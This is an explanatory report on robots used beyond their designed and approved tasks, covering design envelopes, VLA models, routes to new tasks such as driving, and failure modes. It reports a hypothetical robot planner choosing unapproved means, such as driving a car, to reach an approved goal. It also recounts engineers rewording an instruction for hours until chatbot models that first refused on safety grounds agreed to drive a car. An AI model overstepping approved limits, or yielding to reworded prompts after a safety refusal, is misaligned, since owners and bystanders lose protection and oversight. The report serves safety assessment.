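# Robots used for tasks they were not designed or approved for

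## What a robot is designed and approved to do

A robot's maker designs and tests it for certain tasks, but the people who buy it may use it for others. The spread of a robot's use to these other tasks, whether gradual or sudden, is called task creep. It seldom happens with a welding arm on a factory line, but if a robot follows spoken instructions and has hands that can use human tools, a user can give it a new task in one sentence.

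Suppose someone tells NEO, a humanoid robot that the California company 1X sells for the home, to move the family car out of the driveway. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and can hold about 8 kg in one arm, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. Those figures don't obviously rule out pulling a door handle or turning a steering wheel.

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the product announcement, lists folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying as NEO's chores, with opening doors, fetching things and switching off lights available from the first day. 1X does not intend NEO for outdoor use, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, so the robot is outside its maker's stated use on the driveway, even before it touches the car. 1X gives NEO a soft polymer body, light tendon-driven limbs and a head injury criterion (a crash-test measure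 of how badly a blow would hurt someone's head) below 250. These features limit the harm when NEO itself bumps into a person, but they don't make a moving car safer. A 1,500 kg car has a hard body and, rolling at NEO's walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, carries fifty times NEO's kinetic energy.

The car's approval doesn't cover a humanoid robot driving it. An ordinary car's approval covers things like brakes, steering, lights and crash protection, and assumes that a licensed person is at the controls. An automated car's approval also covers the driving system that the carmaker built in and tested. A humanoid in the driver's seat is neither a licensed person nor a built-in driving system. Someone who read both the robot's approval and the car's would still know nothing about the combination, because nobody has checked whether this robot notices a child in the mirror, or what its foot does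 on the pedal when the Wi-Fi drops.

### Five terms for a robot's limits

A robot's design envelope is the set of tasks, loads, speeds, surroundings and users for which its maker designed and tested it. NEO's published specifications give part of its design envelope. It can carry up to 25 kg, its hands can be submerged, and its body can withstand splashes. Its water resistance therefore covers washing dishes but not standing in a shower. The 25 kg limit applies to the hardware, and the specifications don't show whether anyone has tested NEO carrying that much down a staircase past a dog.

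Intended use is what the maker states in the instructions and other product information. For 1X's robot NEO, it includes laundry but not yet cooking, which 1X blocks entirely at first, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. But 1X (2026) announced a software update in January 2026 that it said lets NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". Read literally, this marketing claim sets no limit on the intended use, so an assessor would have to ask 1X whether the claim or the block on cooking defines it.

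Certification is a formal declaration that a product meets written requirements. An independent body issues it or, where the law allows, the maker does. A certificate for a home robot's charger would cover shock and fire, but it wouldn't approve the robot for tasks such as ironing shirts. Trials can begin before certification. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, said that manufacturers were already testing its factory humanoid AIR, while it planned the CE marking (the declaration that a product meets European Union rules) for 2027.

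A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, the case that a robot can safely carry laundry along a hallway while a toddler is at home might rest on measurements of contact force, a record of how reliably the robot detects small children, and tests of what happens when its battery dies mid-step. If the robot carries a pan of hot oil instead, that evidence is still accurate, but it no longer shows that the task is acceptably safe.

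The operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the set of stated conditions under which an automated function is designed to work. For a robot's tidying function, these might be dry, level, lit floors in rooms that the owner has not marked as off limits. Each function has its own ODD, so the same robot could have a broad one for tidying and a very narrow one for answering the front door.

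### Short lists and open lists

Most factory robots are fixed in place and repeat one task indefinitely, according to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A fixed robot has a short task list because its whole setup is specific to the job: the bolted base, the gripper shaped for one part, the program with one path, and the fence. Giving it another job means rebuilding the cell and rewriting the program, so whoever does that work will almost certainly notice that the job has changed.

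A generalist robot takes a task instruction and sensor data as input and attempts many different tasks. Its body is deliberately not specialized for any one of them. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid as a robot that exploits human-scale doors, stairs, furniture and tools, so using almost any object made for human hands is a possible task. The owner can assign a new task in a few seconds of speech, without any engineering. The same researchers argue that a human shape leads people to credit the machine with understanding, and so to expect more than it can deliver. If they are right, people will tend to ask for tasks the robot cannot do.

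A robot's software can be further from its original purpose than its body is. OpenAI did not design its language model Astra to act in the physical world, but when someone connects it to a robotic arm, it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

A robot with an open-ended list of tasks may attempt some that it cannot do. The *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, is meant to help identify which tasks a robot can do. It scores a robot's capabilities from 0 (absent) to 4 (comparable to a human or better) in mobility, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security, then compares these with the scores a given job needs. Loading trucks needs high scores for manipulation, cognition and safety. Operating a machine needs lower scores because the process is more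 structured. When the institute tried the scale on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, it found good progress in mobility, but the robot still fell well short of fully meeting industrial requirements.

The length of a robot's task list also depends on how a company deploys the robot. BMW used Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months in 2025. The robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding, behind additional barriers and partitions. Although it had a general-purpose body, its task list at the plant was about as short as a welding arm's.

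### From an instruction to a movement

Many generalist robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

1. The owner says "fold the towel". Software converts the words into numbers and does the same with the current camera images. The robot adds readings of its own joint positions and, on some machines, of touch.
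2. A large network combines these numbers and works out what the words refer to in the scene and what should happen next. Its output is usually another set of numbers, a kind of compressed goal, and not a plan that a person could read.
3. A faster part of the model takes that goal together with the newest sensor readings and produces the next commands for the joints. In Figure's *Helix* this part runs 200 times a second.
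4. The motors move, the cameras pick up the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

Some earlier VLAs produced movements as tokens, the discrete units in which language models handle text, whereas Helix produces continuous values. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes its successor, in which a single network connects every sensor to every motor. A learned controller for balance and whole-body motion, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code that a reviewer could have read.

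The basic model in this loop never checks whether a task is on an approved list, and this is what matters most to an assessor. It turns "move the car" into joint commands the same way it does "fold the towel". The network learned its responses from examples, mostly of people steering robots and, increasingly, from video of people at work. If the request or the scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those examples, the network still produces a movement. The robot will refuse a task only if the maker adds something that makes it refuse, either in training or as a separate block like the one 1X puts on cooking.

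Nobody can work out a robot's operating limits by inspecting its neural network after training. In June, The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, carried an AFP report in which John Black of Brain Corp called such models non-deterministic and "a black box", nowhere near the safety levels required. Brain Corp's robots each do a single task, such as floor cleaning, so Black has a commercial reason to think so. Still, he seems right that the models are opaque, so people have to write the limits down outside the model and then test whether the robot keeps to them.

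### Three ways of leaving the envelope

A new task, a new setting, or a new user or attachment can each take a robot beyond what it was designed and approved to do. These cases are worth distinguishing because different evidence is missing in each.

A new task is one the maker never tested, even if the robot does it in a familiar place. For example, a robot tested on folding towels might be used to iron them, which could cause burns or a fire that the folding tests would not have revealed. A new setting changes the surroundings or objects but not the task, as when the robot folds towels in a holiday cottage with a steep open staircase. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes working in new settings as the biggest challenge in the field, since even a simple chore is hard for a robot in an unfamiliar home.

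A new user or attachment changes who directs the robot or what it holds. 1X lets owners pilot NEO from anywhere through a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, so the operator might be a trained employee one day and an untrained relative the next. A hedge trimmer extends the robot's reach and makes a stumble more dangerous to bystanders. The car in the driveway is an extreme attachment, and the request to move it falls outside the robot's designed and approved use in all three ways.

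People easily mistake evidence about new settings for evidence about new tasks. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robot had three chores, which were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy, or fold each towel with its corners within an inch of each other. There was no partial credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The robot finished 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* in the Russian daily Kommersant. A version without the preliminary training on video of human behaviour finished about 9%.

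Figure called this "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new to the robot. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* makes clear that the company had already trained it on all three chores elsewhere. The result is therefore useful for judging how the robot handles a new setting, but it gives an assessor almost no evidence about a fourth chore, let alone driving. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also points out that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review. The 56% figure groups trials that left one toy on the floor with trials that somebody had to stop for safety, which a safety engineer would consider very different failures.

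### What humanoid and home robots did in late 2026

Makers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids (those taller than 140 cm) in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics estimate reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty humanoidalne miały podbić świat. Na razie sprzedano ich zaledwie 7 tys*. Alex Zhou, founder of the company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed that year, with only the low thousands actually working. His estimate, relayed in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), may well include shorter machines. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times.

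Humanoid robots that worked steadily did a narrow range of tasks. At BMW, Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports Agility's claims that its Digit warehouse robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours and moved more than 100,000 totes at one logistics site in Georgia. However, Nexithon Technologies reported from Agility's stock-market filing that the company had three robots at its flagship customer and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. According to TechRadar's account of Tesla's third-quarter update, *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026), Elon Musk acknowledged that Optimus still struggled to do varied tasks on its own.

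Home robots were further behind. Figure's 56% success rate is probably the best public number for whole chores in unfamiliar houses. At that rate, if failures were independent, a robot asked to do three chores would finish all three less than one time in five. 1X planned to deliver its first NEO household robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. In one early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania reported that a person wearing a headset controlled it throughout.

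It is hard to tell how much of what the public sees robots do is remote control. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said in AFP's June report that most humanoids on view were "being teleoperated" or kept to very specific paths and chores, but this was an impression and he gave no count. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small tally from late October, covered ten videos from robot makers. Only three, all from Figure, came with a clear statement that the robot was acting by itself. Five had no such label, which doesn't prove that anyone was steering. Some companies are open about using remote operators. Embodied AI starts AIR on every job under a human operator and expects the robot to take over the task within about a month.

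A film of NEO loading a dishwasher under a skilled remote operator shows that the robot's arms, hands and balance are good enough for the task, but it isn't evidence that its neural network could do the task alone. A safety case that relies on the operator's judgement no longer holds once the operator disconnects.

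## How robots come to be given new tasks, including driving

There are at least six ways a robot can come to do a task its maker never tested. Its owner may ask it to do the task, or may give it a tool or a new purpose. A developer may program the task through an open interface, the maker may add it in a software update, or a remote operator may do it by controlling the robot. Finally, the robot's planning software may choose an untested step toward a goal that somebody approved, without any person deciding on that step. Some of these can happen without anyone noticing that the task is new.

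### By request or by repurposing

The easiest way to give a robot a new task is to ask, and the requests can expand gradually. An owner might have a home robot bring in the shopping from the hall, then from the porch the following week, and later from the boot of the car. Next the robot learns to shut the boot. One wet evening, the owner asks it to bring the car nearer to the door. Because each request resembles the one before, the owner may never feel that they are deciding whether the robot should drive.

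There seems to be no documented case of a household customer getting a robot to work outside its design limits this way. In the closest recorded case, which involved no robot, three engineers put a chatbot's model in control of a car in September 2026 with a written instruction of a little under 600 words, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place sans entraînement*. The models they tried often refused at first on safety grounds, and the engineers spent hours changing the instruction before one went ahead, according to Mondo's *ChatGPT sjeo za volan Toyote Corolle*. An assessor who sees a robot refuse a dangerous request once learns little beyond how it responds to that wording.

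In the best-known case of repurposing, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman in July 2016 by sending a bomb-disposal robot towards him with an explosive charge and detonating the charge. The physical task was close to the robot's ordinary work, since it carried an object to a place its operator chose. Design limits that covered only weight and speed might well have allowed it. The limits for a robot that carries things therefore need to cover the purpose of the load as well as its weight.

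An owner can also give a robot a new task without changing its hardware. Hackaday described a research project that used a Unitree G1 humanoid to shake a chair while the person in it played a driving simulator in virtual reality. The robot sat behind the player, held the chair, and used its depth camera to track the chair's position from round markers that the researchers had stuck on it. The simulator sent the robot a live signal for the forces on the virtual car, and the robot moved the chair to match.

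Players enjoyed it and found the motion accurate, but some found the constant vibration tiring, and in some cases it seemed to make virtual-reality sickness worse. No one would think to check for nausea when testing a robot on walking and carrying. The contact was also unusual, because the robot spent the whole session moving a seated person who couldn't see it. A test of collision force would have missed both problems.

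### Through code, updates and remote control

TNG Technology Consulting, a Munich software firm, made a G1 humanoid drive a go-kart by using the robot's programming interface, a set of commands through which outside software can control it. Klingmann and Weyer (2025) describe in *Selbstfahrende humanoide Roboter fährt Go-Kart* how the software was built in layers. They started with a module that controls the robot's joints, then added a go-kart controller on top, and then image analysis. The modules run on ROS 2, a free toolkit for building robot software from separate parts. Judging by the modules' names, only the go-kart controller is specific to karts.

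A maker that publishes an interface like this can't list everything people will do with it. The interface can cap force and speed, but it can't identify the task from a single joint command, because the command to turn the wrist by twenty degrees is the same whether the hand is holding a dishcloth or a steering wheel. Besides writing software, TNG's engineers had to seat the robot firmly, find a way for it to turn the wheel, and arrange the electronics so that the kart could reverse. Anyone in the workshop could see these changes, but a task that needs only new code involves no visible changes to the equipment.

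A maker can change every robot in a fleet overnight with an update. 1X announced such an update for NEO in January 2026, but this was before the planned first deliveries to private homes, so it offers little evidence about customers' robots. No one seems to have recorded what happened after an update gave customers' home humanoids a new task. Depending on the law, such an update may count as a substantial modification, which is a change after sale large enough to require a new assessment of the machine.

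Volvo Cars is adding tasks in smaller steps. Potter, in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*, reported that the carmaker had brought Hexagon's wheeled AEON humanoids into its plant in Ghent, Belgium, where they are learning to place components into two fixtures by copying demonstrations. Volvo plans to move on to harder work, such as handling several parts at once and moving around the production area, only after the robots have shown they can do the first task. A wider pilot is due in the first half of 2027. Potter stressed that the current work is training and validation, not production.

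This is a planned extension, not a new task arriving by update, but it is a useful comparison because the factory can review the evidence for one task before allowing the next. An owner whose home robot gains a new skill overnight has no such opportunity and depends entirely on whatever the maker tested before release.

1X has built remote operation into NEO, with sessions that can be booked. TNG's engineers did something similar in the go-kart project, one stage of which was driving with an Xbox controller. The operator adds human judgement but has to work through the robot's cameras and hands. Someone who can iron a shirt may not be able to do it while wearing a headset and controlling a robot hand they can't feel.

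A remotely operated task can also become autonomous, as Embodied AI plans for AIR. If the maker trains its model on recordings of the sessions, an update could later add a chore that an employee did by remote control in one house to the skills of robots whose owners never booked a session. Anyone who approves the remotely operated version should ask whether the maker trains on those sessions, and what happens to the approval if it does.

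### When the robot picks the means

Someone who sends a robot to buy butter has approved the purchase but may not have considered how the robot will get to the shop. Nitsche, Yaman and colleagues (2025) use this errand in *One Stop Autonomization* to argue for humanoids. In their account, automating the purchase with separate devices means automating a fridge, a digital assistant, a car, a retail system and a delivery robot. A single humanoid "perceives, drives, buys, and delivers" with the ordinary objects that people already use.

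They present this as an advantage, and it could be one for a small firm with old machinery. For a safety engineer, however, the problem is that driving becomes part of an errand that nobody would think to assess as a driving task. Listing "fetch groceries" as an approved task doesn't settle whether the robot may take the car.

The butter errand is a concept, and there seems to be no documented case of a deployed robot choosing an unapproved way to reach an approved goal, but such a case is plausible. Nitsche and colleagues want a common software layer that connects high-level goals to physical actions, so that robots can reuse skills across workflows and sites. A robot with many reusable skills has more ways to reach a goal, including ways its owner didn't have in mind.

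Their proposed safeguard, which they call the "Vorkoster principle" after the German word for a food taster, is to simulate and validate every action before the robot carries it out. A good simulation might show that the robot's foot slips off the brake, but it couldn't determine whether a robot sent for butter is allowed to drive. Somebody has to decide beforehand which steps the robot may take, as well as which goals it may pursue.

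Each route gives somebody a first chance to notice the new task, and an assessor can ask for different records in each case.

| Route | Who could notice first | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks | The user, if the request feels new | Logs of requests, including the ones the robot refused |
| The owner adds a tool or repurposes the robot | The owner, or anyone who sees the robot at work | A list of attachments and of the jobs done with them |
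| A developer uses the interface | The developer | The code, and a log of commands from outside software |
| The maker sends an update | The maker's release team | Test results for each new skill in each software version |
| A remote operator takes over | The operator | Session logs, and whether the maker trains on them |
| The planner chooses the means | Possibly nobody until the robot acts | The intermediate steps, if the robot stores them in readable form |

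The last of these records may not exist, since many vision-language-action models never produce a plan that a person could read.

### Robots and chatbots at the wheel

Researchers have put humanoids in driving seats for more than a decade. Automotive engineers have also taken up the subject. In the full title of its press release *Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2026), the institute for automotive engineering (ika) at RWTH Aachen University asks whether humanoid robots will take over driving.

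In 2015 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, in which the robots' tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, using tools and climbing stairs. Driving was a task from the start, so the teams could prepare both robot and vehicle for it. According to TechRadar's *Forget self-driving cars, the robot can get in and drive for you*, the vehicle was essentially a dune buggy with a knob on the steering wheel. Kento Kawaharazuka and colleagues at the University of Tokyo later wrote that the robot used one arm to steer and needed a special jig to sit on the seat, because humanoids of that kind lacked flexibility and human proportions.

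Press accounts differ on how many robots finished all the tasks, but that number would be little evidence of how well they drove. TechRadar's reporter, who was there, recalled almost a decade later that the driving hardly looked like driving. This is one spectator's memory, and it doesn't include a speed or describe the safety arrangements, but it is consistent with the need for a jig and a knob.

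Kawaharazuka's group tried a body closer to a human driver's. The idea, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot drives car autonomously*, is that a fairly cheap humanoid that could drive any conventional car would save the cost of fitting the car with sensors and computers. The group's robot, Musashi, has 74 artificial muscles, 39 joints, and cameras in movable eyes that can look at the mirrors. It works the accelerator and brake with two feet, which have force sensors and grip well enough not to slip off the pedals.

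In 2024 the researchers described test drives on their university campus in a small electric car. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robots Being Developed to Drive Cars* identifies the car as a 2012 Toyota COMS, to which they had added a computer and a Wi-Fi router for the recognition software. The trial relied on this equipment in the car, but the researchers hope to move it into the robot eventually.

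TechRadar reported that Musashi drove around the campus without incident but never went faster than 5 mph (8 km/h). The robot couldn't get into the car by itself. It also couldn't grip the steering wheel, so it pressed its hands against the wheel and pushed and pulled. One turn took two minutes, according to *Japan releases footage of humanoid in driving seat of micro-EV* on Supercar Blondie, a popular site and a weak source for a measurement. The robot couldn't detect distances and recognised objects only in daylight. Heise online reported that the researchers found the tests encouraging, but that the results weren't good enough to send the robot into road traffic. These press accounts don't describe who could have stopped the car, or how.

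The trial is a helpful comparison for a robot like NEO, though it isn't an example of task creep, since the researchers set Musashi up to drive. Robot hands have improved since then, but if a body modelled on a human driver had this much trouble with a steering wheel on flat ground, a body designed for laundry could easily have more.

TNG Technology Consulting's *Big Techday 25* (2025), an announcement for the company's October 2025 conference, refers to experiments in which the firm let its robot G1PO drive a go-kart at 30 km/h. At that speed, each kilogram of kart and robot has about fourteen times as much kinetic energy as it would at Musashi's top speed. The announcement advertises a talk on what had worked, what had failed and which safety measures the team needed, but does not include any results or identify the test site or safeguards.

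It's also unclear who was steering at 30 km/h. Besides the Xbox controller, Klingmann and Weyer list a depth camera, a motion sensor and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), then a stage with "humans in the loop". People evidently kept some control, but the headings don't show how much or what kind. If a person was steering with the controller, the robot mostly just transmitted that person's thumb movements to the steering wheel. In that case the speed is evidence about the robot's seat, arms and joints, but not about its ability to see a bend.

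The two engineers call the project a learning platform, which is probably fair. In June 2026 the firm presented the robot's technology to a museum audience in Munich, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *Humanoid robot drives a go-kart* (2026). An aggregator also credited Osmosis.AI with a drive in a car park in March 2026, but a second-hand summary is not enough to count as a record of a trial.

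The September 2026 trial used no robot body. The engineers, Aditya Ramabadran, Tobias Gessler and Simon Mahns, call themselves DrivingBench, and Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* describes them as programmers at the American company Axion Math. They rented a Toyota Corolla and connected it to Comma, an open-source system that adds automated driving functions to ordinary cars. A general-purpose model generated driving commands from the images of two cameras, and Comma passed the commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

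They marked out a simple course with cones in an empty car park, with a parking space at the end, and kept the speed low. One person sat at the wheel throughout with a foot over the brake. That person had to press a button on the steering wheel before the car would start and then, Gessler told reporters, mainly had to make sure the model didn't drive into a wall.

Of the four models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course. It took 5 minutes 22 seconds, while a person would have taken less than a minute. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 drove only a few metres, according to Mondo. Superinteressante says only that Claude and Grok didn't get past the halfway point.

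The reports also differ on how many tries Astra needed. Phonandroid says it succeeded on the second, while Mondo says it took several attempts and adjustments. Both could be right if the engineers didn't count runs made while they were still changing the set-up. Even one success in two attempts fits almost any success rate, so the trial shows that Astra can finish this course but doesn't give a useful estimate of how often.

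A single decision sometimes took ten or even twenty seconds while the car kept moving. At 5 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in ten seconds.

Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, described the models as having "no prior training data". Ramabadran made a weaker claim, that the laboratories were very unlikely to have trained their models specifically to drive a real car. The difference matters to anyone citing the drive as proof that a model can do a wholly new task, because only the laboratories know what their training data contained, and it very likely included driving manuals and descriptions of car parks. Ramabadran also said that the aim wasn't to show that connecting ChatGPT to a car is practical.

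None of these trials tested what NEO would have to do in the driveway. Musashi had a body set up for driving and used a microcar with added equipment. The robot in TNG's kart trial had a general-purpose body, but engineers wrote software specifically for it to drive the kart, and people were still involved in the control. Astra drove an ordinary car with general-purpose software, but it sent its commands electronically, so it did not have to turn a wheel by hand or find a pedal.

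The parts now exist separately, and joining them is probably a matter of engineering effort. But the Corolla's main safeguard was a person in the driving seat with a foot over the brake, and a humanoid would take that seat. The owner would be on the pavement or in the passenger seat, without a brake pedal.

### How much evidence there is of unplanned use

All these driving trials were staged. Engineers or researchers chose the vehicle and the task, and in the best-documented trial they also picked an empty site and kept a person ready to brake. The chair-shaking G1 was also part of a research project. Dallas was a real operation, but trained police officers controlled the robot and knew what they were using it for. None of these cases involved a customer impulsively giving a robot an untested task.

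There seems to be no recorded case of a customer getting a humanoid to drive, and no well-documented case of a household owner using one for another task it wasn't designed or approved for. This doesn't show that owners are careful, because very few humanoids have reached private homes. Owners also have little reason to report a task that goes well, and may prefer not to report one that goes wrong.

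Early figures from makers will need careful reading for the same reason. Suppose a company followed 300 home robots for a year and no owner asked one to move a car. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of owners who would ask within a year could still be as high as about 1%, or about 1,000 owners in a fleet of 100,000 robots.

Staged trials can't supply that rate, but they do give some evidence about motive. According to Phonandroid, the DrivingBench engineers just wanted to know whether it was possible, and they went on for hours after the models first refused. Three engineers who can wire a computer into a Corolla are a poor sample of the people who will buy a home robot, and they took precautions that a curious owner might skip. But they needed their wiring skills only because the car had no driver who could take an instruction, and an owner with a humanoid would only need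 to ask it to drive.

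## How robots fail at tasks they were not designed for

A robot can fail at an untested task because of its policy (the trained model that chooses its movements), its body, or safety settings suited to a different job. It may also fail to account for an object's properties, such as that a heater gets hot, or hold a tool whose safeguards work only in a human hand.

### The model moves without signalling doubt

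An owner might ask a robot for the salad dressing after somebody has put the bottle away. The image of the empty table still resembles the many training scenes that included the bottle, so the network produces the movement it learned from those scenes, and the robot's hand closes without grasping anything.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of dressing from a simulated scene, and the robot arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still reached for the dressing.

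If the robots in a model's training recordings always did the same thing in a given scene, the model can learn to copy that behaviour and ignore its instructions, as Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, a paper from Physical Intelligence.

The visible sign of failure is a smooth movement that stays the same when the scene changes. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this on a real UR5e, a common industrial arm. Without extra training for that set-up, the open-source model OpenVLA moved the arm steadily and in nearly the same way whether the researchers had closely copied the training scene or built a new one. Someone watching could easily have mistaken the steady motion for competence.

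### The body reaches its limits

1X's figure of 8 kg for one of NEO's arms is a weight, but the strain on a shoulder joint depends on weight times distance from the shoulder. A 4 kg hedge trimmer with its centre of mass 90 cm from the shoulder strains the joint as much as 8 kg held 45 cm away. A load also affects the robot's balance. If NEO, which weighs 30 kg, held 8 kg half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass would be about 10 cm further forward. With human-sized feet, that is most of the way to the toes, so the robot would have to lean back.

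An overloaded motor takes time to overheat. The heat produced in an electric motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque, so holding twice the load produces about four times the heat. A robot that can lift a shelf for five seconds may overheat if it has to hold the shelf against a wall for five minutes.

The signs are a sagging or trembling arm, quick, small steps to keep balance, an object slipping in the hand, or movements that slow down as the motors heat up.

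Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, classified 413 failed attempts by simulated robots and attributed 75 of them (18%) to objects or forces beyond the machine's limits. Some objects were about as wide as the gripper could open, thin ones slipped out on the way, and others fell where the arm couldn't reach them. The same tasks could succeed from other starting positions, so they were possible but left the robots little margin. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an object is within a robot's limits, because the success may have depended on the starting position.

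### Safety settings that suit another task

Suppose a maker sets a home robot to stop when its hand meets more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kg, because an open palm pushing that hard is unlikely to injure anyone. That limit may be fine for folding towels. If the robot then picks up a kitchen knife while unloading the dishwasher, the software applies the same limit, but the knife's tip concentrates the force. At 50 newtons, a tip of one square millimetre exerts 5,000 times as much pressure as a palm of 50 square centimetres. The knife could cause a deep wound before the robot reached its limit, and the robot would log no fault.

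A limit can also be too strict for a new task. If the same robot tries to open a stiff drawer, it stops every time the pull reaches 50 newtons. If the owner or a developer raises the limit to get the drawer open and doesn't lower it afterward, the higher limit still applies when the robot goes back to folding towels next to a toddler. With the knife, there may be no sign of a problem until the knife touches someone, but here the robot stops repeatedly for no obvious reason, and its settings history shows that someone raised a limit and never lowered it.

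Robots can also get the timing wrong. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a high-level planner and a low-level controller can each work properly but still produce unsafe behaviour together if their timing or their representations of the task don't match. Chu and colleagues describe a simple timing failure in which a program released an object before the arm had arrived. This mistake would matter much more with a pot of soup than with a plastic bottle.

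### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can handle an object gently, avoid collisions, and still create a fire hazard. For example, an owner might ask a robot to clear the floor, and the robot might put a blanket on top of a space heater because that is the nearest flat surface at a convenient height. The blanket could catch fire when the thermostat switches the heater on an hour later.

Sinha and colleagues use "semantic safety" to mean common-sense constraints that a robot can't easily infer from shapes and positions. They give a blanket on a space heater as an example of a failure. Other examples are handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia because someone said "clean the kitchen". In these cases, a robot can have the right force, speed and collision limits and still cause harm, because the danger comes from what the objects are and what people do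 with them.

The mistake often leaves no visible sign when it happens. The room looks tidy and the owner may well be pleased. Sinha and colleagues compare hazards by how much the safety judgement depends on context and by how long the harm takes to appear. A collision is usually low on both scales and the blanket is high on both, so a test that ends when the robot finishes its task would count the blanket as a success.

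Better language models will probably help here, since their training text covers space heaters and bleach. But the robot's hardware still limits what it can do. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that has no sense of smell and so can't detect spoiled milk before serving it.

### The robot and its tool as a new machine

As with the robot and the car, nobody has analysed a robot and a hedge trimmer together. The trimmer's maker assumed a person would hold it.

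Many tools have a trigger that stops the blade when the user lets go, which protects people who stumble because they often drop the tool. A robot hand may keep its grip when the robot falls, because some hands have gears that hold their position without power. The tool would then keep running on the ground. A switch that needs both hands protects the user's fingers, but not an owner standing nearby to give instructions.

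A careful assessor can spot this problem before anyone starts the machine by looking for safeguards that are present but have no effect, such as a trigger that someone has taped down because the robot's fingers couldn't hold it. The tool's manual can help the assessor find others, because many of its warnings assume a user who feels pain, hears a change in the motor or smells smoke.

The policy may also move the robot differently when the robot's body changes. Ai and colleagues put their model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than the arms used in its laundry recordings. The new robot grasped shirts from directly above, whereas the people steering the original robot had tilted its hand. It also put shirts in bags with one arm instead of two. These strategies suited the bigger arms, but no one had demonstrated them, so a hazard analysis based on the recordings wouldn't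 have covered them. A long tool changes a robot's reach and weight in a similar way.

### What happens when researchers change a familiar task

Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Zhou and colleagues argue that LIBERO scores are inflated because the test tasks repeat the training tasks with position shifts too small to see. They altered the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the goal or the surroundings, but kept every task possible, and ran 50 attempts per task.

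OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 scored above 90% on the standard tasks and 0% when the objects were moved or the goal was changed. The newer π0.5 did somewhat better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks after the objects were moved. One model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined both tasks.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined in *LIBERO-Plus* which changes lower success rates the most. They created 10,030 tasks by turning the camera 2 to 10 degrees or moving it up to twice as far away, starting the arm in a different pose, and varying five other things. On the unaltered tasks, π0 succeeded 94% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, 98%.

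The table gives success rates on the altered tasks. The retrained OpenVLA-OFT learned from more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. MCF-Proto, a method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), computes movements relative to what the robot currently observes rather than in fixed coordinates.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
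| Camera position or angle | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
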